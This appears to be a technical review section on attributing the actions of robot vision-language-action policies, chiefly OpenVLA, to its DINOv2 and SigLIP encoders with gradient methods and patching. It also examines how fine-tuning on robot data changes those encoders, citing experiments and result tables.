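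### Choosing a number to explain

A gradient explains one number, so the experimenter has to choose one that reflects the behaviour of interest. This is easy with OpenVLA-OFT because its actions are continuous. The number could be the sideways movement at the first step or the total over the action chunk. Adding up all the coordinates would mix movement with rotation.

Some choices of which quantity to differentiate leave out part of the behaviour. Zhao and colleagues average the actions in a chunk to get a vector u, then differentiate the component of u along its current direction, treating that direction as fixed. The result is almost exactly the gradient of u's length, so a feature that steers the gripper slightly to one side without changing the movement's length scores close to zero. This would make the method a poor choice for testing which encoder locates the mug.

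The original OpenVLA selects the most likely of 256 bins for each coordinate. The selected bin changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient, but each bin's score (its logit) changes smoothly. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) explains that the bins replace the 256 least-used tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary, so their logits are part of the language model's ordinary output. There are two good ways to turn the logits into one number.

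- A logit difference subtracts the logit of one bin from that of another, such as a bin for moving right from a bin for moving left. This removes any shift that affects all the logits equally, which wouldn't change the probabilities.
- The expected bin value multiplies each bin's centre cₖ by its probability pₖ and adds the results: E = Σₖ pₖcₖ. It has the same units as the action.

When the policy is confident, the gradient of the expected value can be close to zero, so the policy can seem to rely on neither encoder. The logit difference doesn't have this problem. Suppose only two bins are plausible, their centres are 1 mm apart and one has probability p. The expected value then changes at a rate of p(1 − p) mm per unit of logit difference, which is 0.25 when p = 0.5 but only 0.001 when p = 0.999.

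OpenVLA also generates its seven tokens in sequence, and each token can affect the next. The simplest approach is to explain one token at a time while keeping the earlier tokens fixed. *Resolving State-Representation Mismatch* (2026) does something similar for a planning model, with a separate diagnostic pass for an action the model has already selected. Keeping the earlier tokens fixed means the scores leave out any effect an encoder has on a later token by changing an earlier one.

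### A score for each stream

Let F be the chosen number, let dᵢ and sᵢ be the DINOv2 and SigLIP vectors for patch i, and let d′ᵢ and s′ᵢ be their reference values. The two scores are

A_D = Σᵢ (∂F/∂dᵢ) · (dᵢ − d′ᵢ)

A_S = Σᵢ (∂F/∂sᵢ) · (sᵢ − s′ᵢ).

A function is nearly linear over small changes, so replacing DINOv2's features with their reference values should lower F by about A_D. If F is in millimetres, so are the scores. When the reference values are zero, the method is called gradient times input.

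To calculate the scores, the experimenter runs the policy once, keeps the joined features and works backwards from F to get the gradients. The first projector layer adds the encoders' contributions together, so both scores depend on the same gradient gᵢ at that layer's output:

A_D = Σᵢ gᵢ · W_D(dᵢ − d′ᵢ), A_S = Σᵢ gᵢ · W_S(sᵢ − s′ᵢ).

The scores differ only because the encoders contribute different amounts in different directions. If the later layers barely respond to small changes, gᵢ is near zero, and so are both scores.

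### Two heat maps from one image

Continuing backwards through the encoders shows which pixels affect F. Changing a pixel in the image x changes both streams, so by the chain rule the gradient is the sum of one term through each encoder:

∂F/∂x = (∂d/∂x)ᵀ ∂F/∂d + (∂s/∂x)ᵀ ∂F/∂s.

Each term is a heat map the size of the image. An ordinary heat map shows only their sum, so it can hide effects that cancel. If brightening a pixel would move the gripper 3 mm to the left through DINOv2 and 3 mm to the right through SigLIP, the ordinary map is blank at that pixel even though both encoders respond to it.

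OpenVLA's six-channel input makes the separate maps easy to obtain, because the gradient for the first three channels passes only through DINOv2 and the gradient for the last three only through SigLIP. Preprocessing scales the colours differently for each encoder, so the experimenter then has to divide each channel's gradient by the same number that preprocessing divided that channel by. Without this step, DINOv2's red gradients would look less than half as large as they should, relative to SigLIP's.

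Both maps also need the same brightness scale. Zhao and colleagues divide the gradient on the target object by the total for the image, which is reasonable when comparing versions of one policy. Dividing each encoder's gradients by their own total would make the two maps equally bright even if one encoder had a hundred times the effect of the other.

### Integrated gradients

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a straight path from the reference values to the real features. At a fraction α of the way along the path, the features are d′ + α(d − d′) and s′ + α(s − s′). DINOv2's score is

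IG_D = Σᵢ (dᵢ − d′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂dᵢ at α) dα,

and SigLIP's has the same form. The scores satisfy a property called completeness:

IG_D + IG_S = F(d, s) − F(d′, s′).

This holds because the gradients, multiplied by the changes in the features, give the rate at which F changes along the path. Adding up that rate from start to finish gives the total change in F. In practice, the experimenter averages the gradients at perhaps 50 points on the path, which takes 50 forward and backward passes. If the two scores don't add up to the change in F, the average needs more points.

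A small example shows how the methods differ. Suppose the two streams are single numbers, d and s, both equal to 1, with reference values of 0, and the output is d × s. The gradient for d is s, which is 1, and the reverse holds for s, so gradient times input gives 1 for each encoder. Along the path from the reference values to the actual ones, each gradient rises steadily from 0 to 1, so integrated gradients give 0.5 each. Removing either encoder lowers the output from 1 to 0, a drop of 1. The table adds two other outputs, with DINOv2's value first in each pair.

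| Output | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients | Drop when one is removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| d × s | 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 and 1 |
| d × s² | 1 and 2 | 0.33 and 0.67 | 1 and 1 |
| d + s, but never above 1 | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 and 0 |

Like Shapley values, integrated gradients can't distinguish an output that needs both encoders (the first row) from one for which either encoder alone is enough (the last row). In the second row, integrated gradients give SigLIP twice as much credit as the other encoder because the output depends on its square, although removing either encoder has the same effect. The Shapley values would be 0.5 for each encoder in all three rows.

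Equal credit for d × s is partly a convention, since completeness alone doesn't determine how to divide the credit. If a path restored DINOv2 first and SigLIP second, DINOv2 would score 0 and SigLIP 1, which also add up to the change in output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that several sets of reasonable requirements lead to the straight-path version, but that each relies on assumptions made in advance, including the choice of path.

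### What can distort the scores

Comparing the raw size of the gradients is a mistake because gradient size depends on the scale of the features. Multiplying DINOv2's features by ten and dividing W_D by ten would leave the policy's behaviour unchanged but make DINOv2's gradients ten times smaller. Multiplying the gradients by (d − d′) cancels this effect. SigLIP also has 12.5% more features per patch than DINOv2, so adding up absolute gradients would give SigLIP a larger total even if the typical gradient were the same for both.

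Signed scores can cancel across patches. Suppose DINOv2's features push the gripper 5 mm to the right through one patch and 4 mm to the left through another, while SigLIP's push it 1 mm to the right through a single patch. Both streams have a signed total of 1 mm, but the absolute values add up to 9 mm for DINOv2 and 1 mm for SigLIP. The signed total better estimates the effect of silencing a whole stream, while the absolute total includes the contributions that cancel.

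Adding up absolute scores makes small random errors in 256 patches accumulate instead of cancelling. The total also depends on when the experimenter takes absolute values. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) applies integrated gradients to vision-language models, adds up the signed scores within each token, then takes absolute values to compare the image with the text. Taking absolute values of individual features first would give a larger total. The order also matters when averaging over images, because an encoder that correctly steers the gripper left in half the scenes and right in the other half could have an average signed score of zero.

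Gradients can miss reliance entirely where the output is flat. An output that rises with d and levels off once d reaches 0.3 has a gradient of zero at d = 1, even though removing d eliminates the output. *GrAInS* (2025) describes this problem, known as saturation, and reports that integrated gradients were more reliable than ordinary gradients or gradients averaged over noisy copies of the input in tests on language and vision-language models. Integrated gradients help because their path passes through the region where the output is still rising, but in a robot policy that region may consist of scaled-down features that no real image would produce.

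The choice of reference value can reverse the ranking of the encoders even for a simple output. Suppose F = 2d + s, where d is a DINOv2 feature that is 5 in every image, and s is a SigLIP feature that is 5 in this image but 1 on average. With zeros as the reference, DINOv2 scores 10 and SigLIP scores 5. With averages, DINOv2 scores 0 and SigLIP scores 4. Both rankings are correct, but the first measures the effect of each feature's full value and the second measures only the effect of its difference from the average. Because the output is linear, gradient times the difference from the reference, integrated gradients and replacing the feature with its reference value all give the same scores.

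*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* suggests a black image as the reference for image networks and notes that one can usually choose a reference for which the prediction is near zero. This may not work for a robot policy. Zhang and colleagues cite several studies in which policies kept producing a similar trend of actions with all visual input masked. The scores explain only the difference between the actions produced with real features and with reference features. If the policy moves 30 mm forward with reference features and 32 mm with real ones, the encoders' scores add up to only 2 mm.

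Scores from one time step are also a poor guide to a whole rollout. Averaging over time can hide an encoder that matters only when the gripper closes, because most steps may be part of a long approach. Like action error, gradients calculated from recorded data leave out the effect of each action on later images. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026) argues that measuring an input's contribution to final success requires changing the input during execution and following the consequences.

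### Estimating a swap from gradients

Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate what would happen if an experimenter replaced some of a network's internal values with those from another input. For a swap that gives DINOv2's stream the features of image B while everything else comes from image A, the estimate is

ΔF ≈ Σᵢ (∂F/∂dᵢ at A) · (dᵢᴮ − dᵢᴬ).

This is the earlier score with the donor image as the reference value and the sign reversed. Measuring the real effect, F(dᴮ, sᴬ) − F(dᴬ, sᴬ), requires another run of the policy.

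With only two streams, the approximation saves little computation, because two extra forward passes give the exact effects of swapping DINOv2 and SigLIP for one prediction, and an estimate also needs a backward pass. It is more useful for testing each patch of each encoder separately, which would otherwise take 512 real swaps for a single camera image. Trying many donors also takes little extra computation, since each new donor only has to pass through the vision encoders. Repeated full runs can be slow. Zhang and colleagues took 5.18 seconds to run π0.5 with 100 random masks, compared with 0.079 seconds for one ordinary prediction.

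The estimate assumes that F keeps changing at the rate measured at image A, which may not be true for a change as large as a full swap. *AtP* (2024) identified two reasons why attribution patching can miss important parts of a language model. First, when attention is almost entirely on one token, small changes barely affect it, so the gradient is small even when a larger change could redirect it. Second, positive and negative effects can cancel. Both could happen in Llama 2 when one encoder's features change.

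### Estimates compared with real patching

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) checked attribution patching against real patching in two robot policies, GR00T N1.7 and π0.5. The study used 10,000 recorded steps from LIBERO's long tasks and changed only the instruction. The changes included synonyms, more general words, opposite directions, objects that weren't in the scene and an empty instruction. Wulff and Cangelosi then restored internal values from the original instruction, one layer at a time, in the part of each policy that generates actions.

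| Policy | Pearson correlation | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 | 0.946 | 0.972 |
| π0.5 | 0.089 | 0.097 |

The Pearson correlation measures how close the relationship between the estimated and real effects is to a straight line, and the Spearman correlation compares only their order. Attribution patching did well by both measures on GR00T N1.7, but on π0.5 its estimates had almost no relationship with the real effects. The reported p-value for π0.5 implies about 60 comparisons. If those comparisons were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the Pearson correlation would be roughly −0.2 to 0.3, so chance probably can't explain the gap between the two policies.

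Instructions with a reversed direction, such as "left" instead of "right", caused some of the worst errors on π0.5. In four layers, the estimated effect was near zero or slightly positive, while the real effect was strongly negative. Excluding these instructions raised the Spearman correlation to 0.251 but left the Pearson correlation at 0.097, so they weren't the only problem.

Wulff and Cangelosi report that the estimates for π0.5 were generally too small, especially in early layers, and explain this by the greater number of nonlinear steps between an early layer and the output. But they also write that, apart from reversed directions, the estimates followed the real effects reasonably well in early layers and fell further short in later ones. So it is clearer that the method fails on this policy than where it fails.

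Part of the gradient attribution's error may come from applying it to the squared error of the policy's prediction. Suppose a prediction is 0.1 too high and patching raises it by another 0.3. The squared error rises from 0.01 to 0.16, an increase of 0.15, but the gradient predicts an increase of only 0.06. If patching lowers the prediction by 0.3 instead, the squared error rises by 0.03 while the gradient predicts a fall of 0.06. Explaining an action coordinate directly would avoid this problem. The use of squared error can't be the whole explanation for π0.5, though, because the same kind of measure was used for GR00T N1.7.

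These results are a reason for caution about scores taken at the encoders. A change to OpenVLA's DINOv2 features passes through the projector and all of Llama 2 before it affects the action, so the estimate could go wrong at many nonlinear steps. But the evidence is indirect, because Wulff and Cangelosi did not patch any vision encoder or change any images. The good results on GR00T N1.7 also show that attribution patching can work in a robot policy. An experimenter would have to test whether it works in OpenVLA.

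### Checking a sample of real swaps

A practical check is to compare the estimated and real effects of swapping each stream on about 200 pairs of images from different tasks and stages of movement. This takes 400 real swaps. The pairs should include changes as large as those in the main analysis, because the estimate could be accurate when a mug moves 1 cm but inaccurate when the whole scene is different.

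The estimates can correlate perfectly with the real effects for each encoder and still misstate the encoders' relative importance. If the estimates are exactly half the real effects for DINOv2 and equal to them for SigLIP, DINOv2's importance relative to SigLIP's comes out half as large as it should be. The experimenter should therefore plot the real effects against the estimates for each encoder and compare the slopes and how often the estimates have the right sign.

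It also helps to move the features only 1% of the way toward the donor's. The estimate should then be very close to the real effect. If it isn't, the code probably has a bug, unless numerical rounding is hiding such a small change. If the estimate is close for the 1% move but not for the full swap, the policy is responding nonlinearly.

*AtP* describes a way to check for effects that the estimated scores for individual patches missed. The experimenter sets aside the patches with high estimated scores, then actually swaps random groups of the others. A large change in the action would show that at least one group contains something important. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a reliability score to flag doubtful estimates, and corrects only those estimates by also accounting for changes in the gradient.

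Integrated gradients can also be used when the estimates fail. If the path moves only DINOv2's features from image A to image B and keeps SigLIP's fixed, completeness guarantees that the patch scores add up to the exact effect of the real swap. This takes many passes, and a real swap measures the whole stream's effect at least as well, but integrated gradients also divide that effect among the patches.

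### Gradient attribution on robot policies

Researchers have applied gradient attribution to several policies that control robots or vehicles. *Run-time Observation Interventions Make Vision-Language-Action Models More Visually Robust* (2024) used Grad-CAM, a method that weights a network's internal values by their gradients, on the robot policy Octo-Base. *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026) used integrated gradients to measure how strongly different inputs support a navigation model's chosen actions. *TuringPAI* (2026) used integrated gradients to compare two versions of a driving model across seven camera views. Its heat maps suggest that one version focuses more on key objects, but the comparison is qualitative.

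In *Look Before Acting*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied Grad-CAM to OpenVLA, π0 and a policy of their own, using 1,500 recorded trajectories from BridgeData V2. In all three policies, the visual tokens that scored high in the language model's early layers were mostly on the robot arm and the object, while in deeper layers the high scores spread to less relevant regions. The researchers then zeroed the tokens for the arm, the object and the area between them, one layer at a time. Action error rose substantially when they did this in early layers and barely changed in the deepest.

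Luo and colleagues conclude that deeper layers make too little use of visual information. Alternatively, the earlier layers may have already copied what the policy needs from the visual tokens into the tokens that produce the action, so erasing the visual tokens no longer matters. Neither explanation distinguishes DINOv2 from SigLIP, because every score and every masked token combines the two.

No published study seems to have split gradient attribution by encoder in OpenVLA or a similar policy. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) changed the activity of neurons in OpenVLA's Llama 2, after the two encoders' streams had merged. Luo and colleagues' calculation stops at the visual tokens, but continuing it backwards through the projector would give a separate score for each encoder.

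## What fine-tuning on robot data does to the vision backbone

Training OpenVLA on 970,000 robot demonstrations changes the weights of both its vision encoders, and adapting the policy to a new robot or a benchmark such as LIBERO usually changes them again.

Fine-tuning the vision backbone affects every test of reliance, because averages or donor features computed with the original DINOv2 may not suit the version inside the policy. Most evidence about what robot training changes concerns both encoders together, or the whole model, rather than DINOv2 or SigLIP alone.

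### Policies with frozen encoders did worse

Developers of vision-language models often freeze the vision encoders to preserve what they learned from internet images. *OpenVLA* reports that freezing them worked badly for robots. The team suspects that the pretrained features lack the fine spatial detail needed for precise control.

An appendix compares frozen and tuned encoders in policies trained on BridgeData V2. The team used two base models, each with one encoder. The table covers the tasks on which they tested both versions.

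| Base model | Trials per version | Successes, frozen | Successes, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP model | 40 | 23 | 30 |
| LLaVA 1.5 (reproduction) | 20 | 5 | 18 |
| Total | 60 | 28 (46.7%) | 48 (80.0%) |

The LLaVA policy accounts for 13 of the 20 extra successes but only a third of the trials. The team stopped some tests of frozen encoders early because the robot was unstable and almost never succeeded, so the full gap for LLaVA may be larger. For SigLIP, the gap is 17.5 percentage points with a standard error of about 10, so it is much less certain. Neither policy had a fused backbone, so we can't tell from these results whether DINOv2, SigLIP or both need to change in OpenVLA.

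The team also tested ways of adapting a trained, SigLIP-only version of OpenVLA to a Franka robot arm, with 33 rollouts for each method.

| What the team trained | Parameters trained | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 7,188 million | 69.7 ± 7.2% |
| Low-rank updates (LoRA) to every linear layer | 98 million | 68.2 ± 7.5% |
| Encoder, token embeddings and last language-model layer | 914 million | 62.1 ± 7.9% |
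| Everything except the encoder | 6,760 million | 47.0 ± 6.9% |
| Token embeddings and last language-model layer | 465 million | 30.3 ± 6.1% |

The encoder has 6% of the parameters, but freezing it lowered success by 23 points, or about 2.3 standard errors. Because this encoder had already been trained on robot data, the experiment tests whether it needs to adapt again to a new scene.

Freezing the encoder lowered the score only in familiar conditions, where the fully tuned policy scored 18.5 out of 22 and the one with a frozen encoder scored 10. In unfamiliar conditions, the frozen version did slightly better, with 5.5 out of 11 against 4.5. Eleven trials are too few to show that freezing the encoder helps there, but there is no sign in them that tuning it does.

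Kachaev, Kolosov and colleagues (2025) provide the main evidence on the fused backbone in *Don't Blind Your VLA*. They adapted the released OpenVLA to simulated tasks using 1,400 demonstrations and tested it in 13 conditions that differed from training, such as new objects, backgrounds and starting positions. Success ranged from 23% to 81% with ordinary fine-tuning but only from 1% to 5% with the vision backbone frozen.

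They think the frozen features became mismatched with the rest of the policy as it learned. That can't be inevitable, since the Franka policy still succeeded nearly half the time with a frozen encoder. The move to simulation may have made freezing more harmful, because OpenVLA's original robot data came entirely from the real world. The frozen policy also may never have learned the task, and tests in unfamiliar conditions alone can't rule that out.

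Tuning helps overall, and Sun and colleagues' 23-point gain with a DINOv3 encoder fits this pattern. But none of these experiments froze one half of a fused backbone while tuning the other.

### Colour survived, but knowledge of symbols declined

Kachaev and colleagues also tested what OpenVLA had forgotten. They created simulated scenes with several boards, each showing a picture such as an arrow or a weather icon. They asked both OpenVLA and Prismatic, the model it starts from, whether they could see a particular board and, if so, whether it was on the left, in the centre or on the right. The answer had to be right on both points.

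| Type of picture | Prismatic | OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Public-information signs | 62% | 24% |
| Weather icons | 62% | 32% |
| Arrows | 47% | 26% |
| Traffic signs | 48% | 29% |
| Shapes | 59% | 40% |
| Laundry symbols | 37% | 30% |
| Odd and even numbers | 45% | 43% |
| Colours | 69% | 69% |

The uncertainties are two or three points, so most of the declines are far too large to be noise. Kachaev and colleagues suggest that the model lost knowledge that robot data doesn't require. A robot often needs colour to choose the right object but rarely needs to recognize a "no dogs" sign. This is plausible, though they didn't vary the training data to test it.

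Robot training teaches OpenVLA to produce action tokens instead of sentences, so it might also have become worse at answering questions without forgetting what the pictures mean. Shi, Ren and colleagues warn that this can distort such tests (*VLA-Trace*, 2026). It probably isn't the whole explanation here, because the colour questions required the same kind of answer and its score on them didn't fall.

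Even if the knowledge is gone, this test of the whole model can't show where the loss occurred. SigLIP might still produce different features for a sun and a cloud while Llama 2 no longer connects those features with the word "sunny".

### Were the encoders damaged?

In two other tests, Kachaev and colleagues examined the language model's internal workings. In the first, they asked each model about photographs of cups, bottles and knives and extracted its internal vectors for the object's name. The vectors formed separate clusters in Prismatic but overlapped in OpenVLA. In the second, OpenVLA's attention was less focused on the relevant object than that of Qwen2.5-VL, another vision-language model. Robot training may not be responsible for that difference, because Qwen2.5-VL isn't OpenVLA's base model.

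A third test comes closer to measuring the encoders themselves. Kachaev and colleagues averaged each model's visual features over the patches and trained a linear readout to classify photographs into 100 categories. The readout's accuracy was 79.9% for the released OpenVLA and 77.5% after ordinary fine-tuning on their simulated tasks. They took the features from "intermediate visual layers", which could mean layers of the encoders or visual tokens inside Llama 2. They report no score for Prismatic, so the small drop reflects only the second round of robot training.

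They then tried to limit the damage by adding a loss term that kept OpenVLA's visual features close to those of another vision model, C-RADIOv3. They applied it either to the output of OpenVLA's vision backbone or to the visual tokens in a middle layer of Llama 2. The table shows average success in the 13 unfamiliar conditions, grouped by type.

| Where they applied the extra term | New objects and instructions | New textures and backgrounds | New positions and poses |
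|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 53% | 66% | 33% |
| Vision backbone | 55% | 66% | 38% |
| Llama 2 | 61% | 72% | 39% |

Kachaev and colleagues conclude that most of the damage occurs in the middle and later layers, where the model combines vision with language. The evidence is indirect, because the best place to intervene isn't necessarily where the damage happened. The gradient from the loss term applied to Llama 2 also passes back through the encoders, so the term may have worked partly by changing them.

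The intervention also restored little of OpenVLA's ability to recognise symbols. Its score rose from 69% to 82% on colours and from 40% to 48% on shapes, but stayed about the same or fell slightly on arrows, traffic signs and weather icons. Robot performance therefore improved even though OpenVLA didn't recover all of Prismatic's abilities.

*Enhancing Generalization in Vision–Language–Action Models by Preserving Pretrained Representations* (Grover, Gopalkrishnan and colleagues, 2025) exam​ines the vision encoders directly by comparing their features for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, before and after robot training. In two-dimensional plots of these features, the categories were less clearly separated after ordinary robot training. This suggests that the encoders lost some of their original organization, although such plots can distort distances and these don't show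 DINOv2 and SigLIP separately.

### Keeping one encoder frozen

Grover and colleagues compromised between freezing the whole backbone and training all of it. Their policies have one frozen encoder, which keeps its pretrained features, and one trainable encoder, which can adapt to the robot. The code joins the two sets of features before passing them on.

π0 has a single encoder, so the method adds a frozen copy of it. OpenVLA already has two, so the method freezes one and trains the other without adding anything to the model. Training on RT-1, a set of robot demonstrations, started from the original vision-language models, so the frozen encoder had never learned from robot data.

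The OpenVLA versions were tested on four simulated tasks, with 300 attempts at each. Some versions also wrote actions as strings of digits instead of using OpenVLA's action tokens, and some were trained on ordinary images and questions alongside the robot data.

| Other changes to OpenVLA | Both encoders trained | One encoder frozen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.0% | 55.6% |
| Actions written as digits | 50.3% | 69.0% |
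| Actions written as digits, plus image-and-question data | 78.2% | 78.5% |

Freezing one encoder raised success by about 20 points in the first two rows, far more than chance variation between rollouts could explain. The benefit almost disappeared when the policy also trained on ordinary images and questions, perhaps because that data already prevented most of the damage freezing was meant to prevent.

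The effect of freezing one encoder varied by task, which the average in the last row does not show. Success rose from 78% to 90% at picking up a can but fell from 62% to 54% at opening a drawer. Freezing the encoder raised average success from 73.1% to 76.6% when backgrounds, lighting, textures and camera positions varied. When the experimenters masked the background, the gain was only 0.2 points.

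These comparisons show that OpenVLA can work well when only one of its encoders is fine-tuned, but not which encoder the finished policy uses. The policy might get almost all of its visual information from the fine-tuned encoder, or use the frozen one to identify objects and the fine-tuned one to guide the gripper.

A linear readout classified the CIFAR-10 photographs more accurately from Grover and colleagues' policies than from ordinary ones. If the readout also received the frozen encoder's features, part of that advantage was guaranteed, because fine-tuning can't degrade them. In that case, the higher accuracy also wouldn't show that the policy relies on those features.

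### Measuring drift with CKA

Representation drift is the change in an encoder's features for the same images between two training stages. One common measure is linear centred kernel alignment (CKA). The experimenter runs the same images through both versions of a network and puts the features into two matrices, X and Y, with one row per image and one column per feature. After subtracting each column's average, the score is

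CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

CKA ranges from 0 to 1 and is high when images with similar features in one version also have similar features in the other. Rotating all the features together, or multiplying them all by the same number, doesn't change it.

Suppose a feature is −1 when the mug is on the left, 0 in the centre and 1 on the right. The table shows three ways training might change the feature.

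| Values after training (left, centre, right) | CKA with the original | Can a new readout find the mug? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, −1 | 1 | Yes |
| 1, −2, 1 | 0 | No, because left and right look the same |
| −1, 0, 1, plus a second feature with values 3, −6, 3 | 0.04 | Yes |

In the first row, CKA is 1, but a readout trained on the old feature would confuse left with right. In the last row, CKA is close to zero even though the original feature hasn't changed, because the new feature varies much more. CKA measures how much the overall pattern of similarities has changed, not whether specific information is still present.

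### Drift in OpenVLA and π0.5

Shi and colleagues used CKA to compare three stages of OpenVLA and π0.5: the original vision-language model, the policy after general robot training and the policy after fine-tuning on LIBERO. For each LIBERO example, they averaged the vectors in each transformer layer separately over the visual tokens, the text tokens and both together. They compared each layer with the same layer at another stage, then averaged the CKA scores over layers.

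In OpenVLA, the visual and combined vectors changed more than the text vectors. In π0.5, the text vectors changed most.

These vectors come from the language model, where OpenVLA's two streams have already merged, so the results can't show which encoder changed more. The projector or Llama 2 could even have changed the visual tokens while both encoders stayed the same. Averaging over tokens also removes most information about where things are, so it could hide changes that matter for guiding a gripper.

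Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare their CKA scores with those of random features. This comparison is useful because CKA can be high by chance when there are more features than images. For example, two unrelated sets of 4,096 random features (the width of Llama 2's vectors) would have a CKA of about 0.93 on 300 images. Shi and colleagues therefore emphasize differences between stages and token types instead of absolute scores.

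They also tested which tokens each policy needed by blocking the action tokens from attending to the text or the image. The success rates are averages over four LIBERO suites, with 200 attempts per suite.

| Policy | Nothing blocked | Text blocked | Image blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 83.1% | 1.0% |
| OpenVLA | 70.5% | 0.0% | 23.4% |

The text vectors had changed most in π0.5, but blocking the text lowered its success by only 14 points, and blocking just the instruction words by 1.3. OpenVLA failed every time without its text vectors, even though they had changed less than its visual ones.

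These results show that the tokens that drift most aren't necessarily the ones the action depends on most. They don't establish that OpenVLA depends more on language than on vision. Its text tokens come after the image and can absorb visual information, so blocking them may remove some of that information too. In π0.5, the visual tokens can absorb the instruction before the policy generates an action, so the instruction may still have an effect after the experimenter blocks the instruction tokens.

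### Testing an encoder after it has changed

An average computed with the original encoder can be a poor reference value for the tuned one. Suppose a DINOv2 feature averages 0.2 before robot training and 1.2 afterwards, and usually varies by about 0.1 between images. Replacing it with the old average would lower it by about ten times its normal variation. If μ_old and μ_new are the averages for the whole stream, using the old ones adds an unwanted shift of

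W_D (μ_old − μ_new)

to the projector's first layer. As with zeros, the robot might then fail because of the shift and not because it lacks information.

The experimenter therefore has to recompute the averages for every fine-tuned copy of the policy. This includes copies trained with LoRA, since OpenVLA's recipe applies LoRA to the encoders' linear layers too. With Grover and colleagues' design, the frozen encoder's old averages still work if the images come from the same cameras and scenes, but the trained encoder needs new ones.

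Even with correct averages, averaging out one encoder's stream can remove information other than what the experimenter had in mind. When Shi and colleagues replaced the robot with background in OpenVLA's images, the model's average success on LIBERO fell from 69.5% to 0.1%. Their edit affected both encoders, but averaging out one stream could also remove the arm's position from it. If the robot then fails, the cause may be missing information about the arm rather than about the mug.

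Donor features also have to come from the policy's current encoder. If an experimenter saved features of image B with the original DINOv2 and inserts them while the policy views image A, the swap changes both the image and the encoder. The same check as for silencing, overwriting the stream with image A's own saved features, should reveal the mismatch.

Readouts need retraining for the same reason. Comparing an old readout with a new one helps distinguish a changed coding from lost information.

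| Readout trained on old features | Readout retrained on new features | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | The information is still there in a similar form |
| Fails | Works | The coding has changed |
| Fails | Fails | The information is gone, or this kind of readout can't find it |

The last result is ambiguous because a linear readout can miss information that a more flexible one would recover. Averaging features over patches can also hide the mug's position, even if individual patches still encode it. The experimenter should therefore apply the readout to individual patches, and perhaps try a small nonlinear readout, before concluding that training erased the information.

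Drift measured at the encoders still doesn't show how much the policy relies on each one. Fine-tuning can change an encoder's features a lot in ways that later layers ignore. If DINOv2 already provided the position information the robot needed, training might hardly change it, but the policy could still fail without it.

An encoder's weights can drift far during fine-tuning even if the encoder has little influence on the policy's actions. Common optimizers such as Adam rescale their updates, so a small, steady gradient can change the weights as much as a large one. Large drift still suggests that the encoder's features affected the training loss at some point, because otherwise the encoder would have received no gradient.

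## The DINOv2 and SigLIP branches compared after fine-tuning

Three projects have changed or examined DINOv2 and SigLIP separately, in OpenVLA or in policies with the same two encoders. Their results are relevant to the common claim that DINOv2 supplies geometry and SigLIP supplies meaning. Results from two of the projects also seem to conflict on whether robot training damages or improves DINOv2's ability to represent space.

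### Estimating depth from DINOv2's features

Dey, Zaech and colleagues (2024), in *ReVLA*, tested whether OpenVLA's DINOv2 still supports depth estimation, which means predicting how far each part of an image is from the camera. They applied two readouts to features from the original DINOv2 and from OpenVLA's fine-tuned copy, one linear and the other a dense prediction transformer (DPT), a larger network that can learn more complicated relationships.

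The original features gave high-quality depth maps, especially with the DPT. With the fine-tuned features, the linear readout gave maps without detail, and the DPT predicted the same depth everywhere. Dey and colleagues call this catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old ability while learning something new.

The published evidence is a set of example images, with no named dataset or error scores. Dey and colleagues attribute OpenVLA's trouble with unfamiliar objects to forgetting in both encoders, but they report no depth test for SigLIP. Later papers tend to omit these limits. For example, *VLA-GSE* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) lists ReVLA among the works showing that full fine-tuning causes forgetting.

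The most important missing detail is whether Dey and colleagues retrained the readouts on the fine-tuned features. If they reused readouts trained on the original DINOv2, the failure is unsurprising, and the fine-tuned features might still contain depth information in a different form.

If they did retrain the readouts, the linear result would be good evidence that depth had become harder to extract. The DPT result would still be puzzling, because a DPT is more flexible than a linear readout and should do at least as well if its training succeeds, yet it did worse. Old readouts or failed DPT training would explain this pattern more easily than a loss of depth information would.

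The layer used for the depth readout could also matter. OpenVLA uses DINOv2's second-to-last layer, so the last layer receives no gradient during robot training and stays the same while the layers below it change. A readout attached to the last layer might therefore fail even if the features that reach the policy still contain depth. *ReVLA* doesn't specify which layer it used.

### Restoring the original encoders

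Dey and colleagues then tried to undo the damage by moving the encoders back to their original weights while the rest of the policy adapted. They started with OpenVLA and trained it on Fractal, the RT-1 robot data, which has about 73,500 demonstrations. At each stage, an encoder's weights were a mixture of its robot-trained and original weights:

θ = (1 − α) θ_OpenVLA + α θ_original.

Dey and colleagues raised α by 0.1 every 10,000 steps, over 100,000 steps in total, until only the original weights remained. The encoders did not learn from the robot data during this time. In a simpler "flip" version, they restored the original weights at the start and trained the rest of the policy for the same number of steps.

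They tried both schedules on DINOv2 alone and on the two encoders together. When they restored only DINOv2, SigLIP stayed frozen at its OpenVLA weights. They did not restore SigLIP alone.

In the main test, a simulated robot had to lift a pear, a mustard bottle or a tomato can, none of which appeared in the robot data. Each policy made 36 attempts with each object by itself and 36 with it among distracting objects, for a total of 216.

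| Policy | Object alone | With distractors | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 22.2% | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| OpenVLA, trained further on Fractal | 18.5% | 8.4% | 13.5% |
| DINOv2 restored at once | 22.3% | 20.4% | 21.3% |
| DINOv2 restored gradually | 30.6% | 21.3% | 25.9% |
| Both restored at once | 33.0% | 24.1% | 28.7% |
| Both restored gradually | 34.0% | 21.3% | 27.8% |

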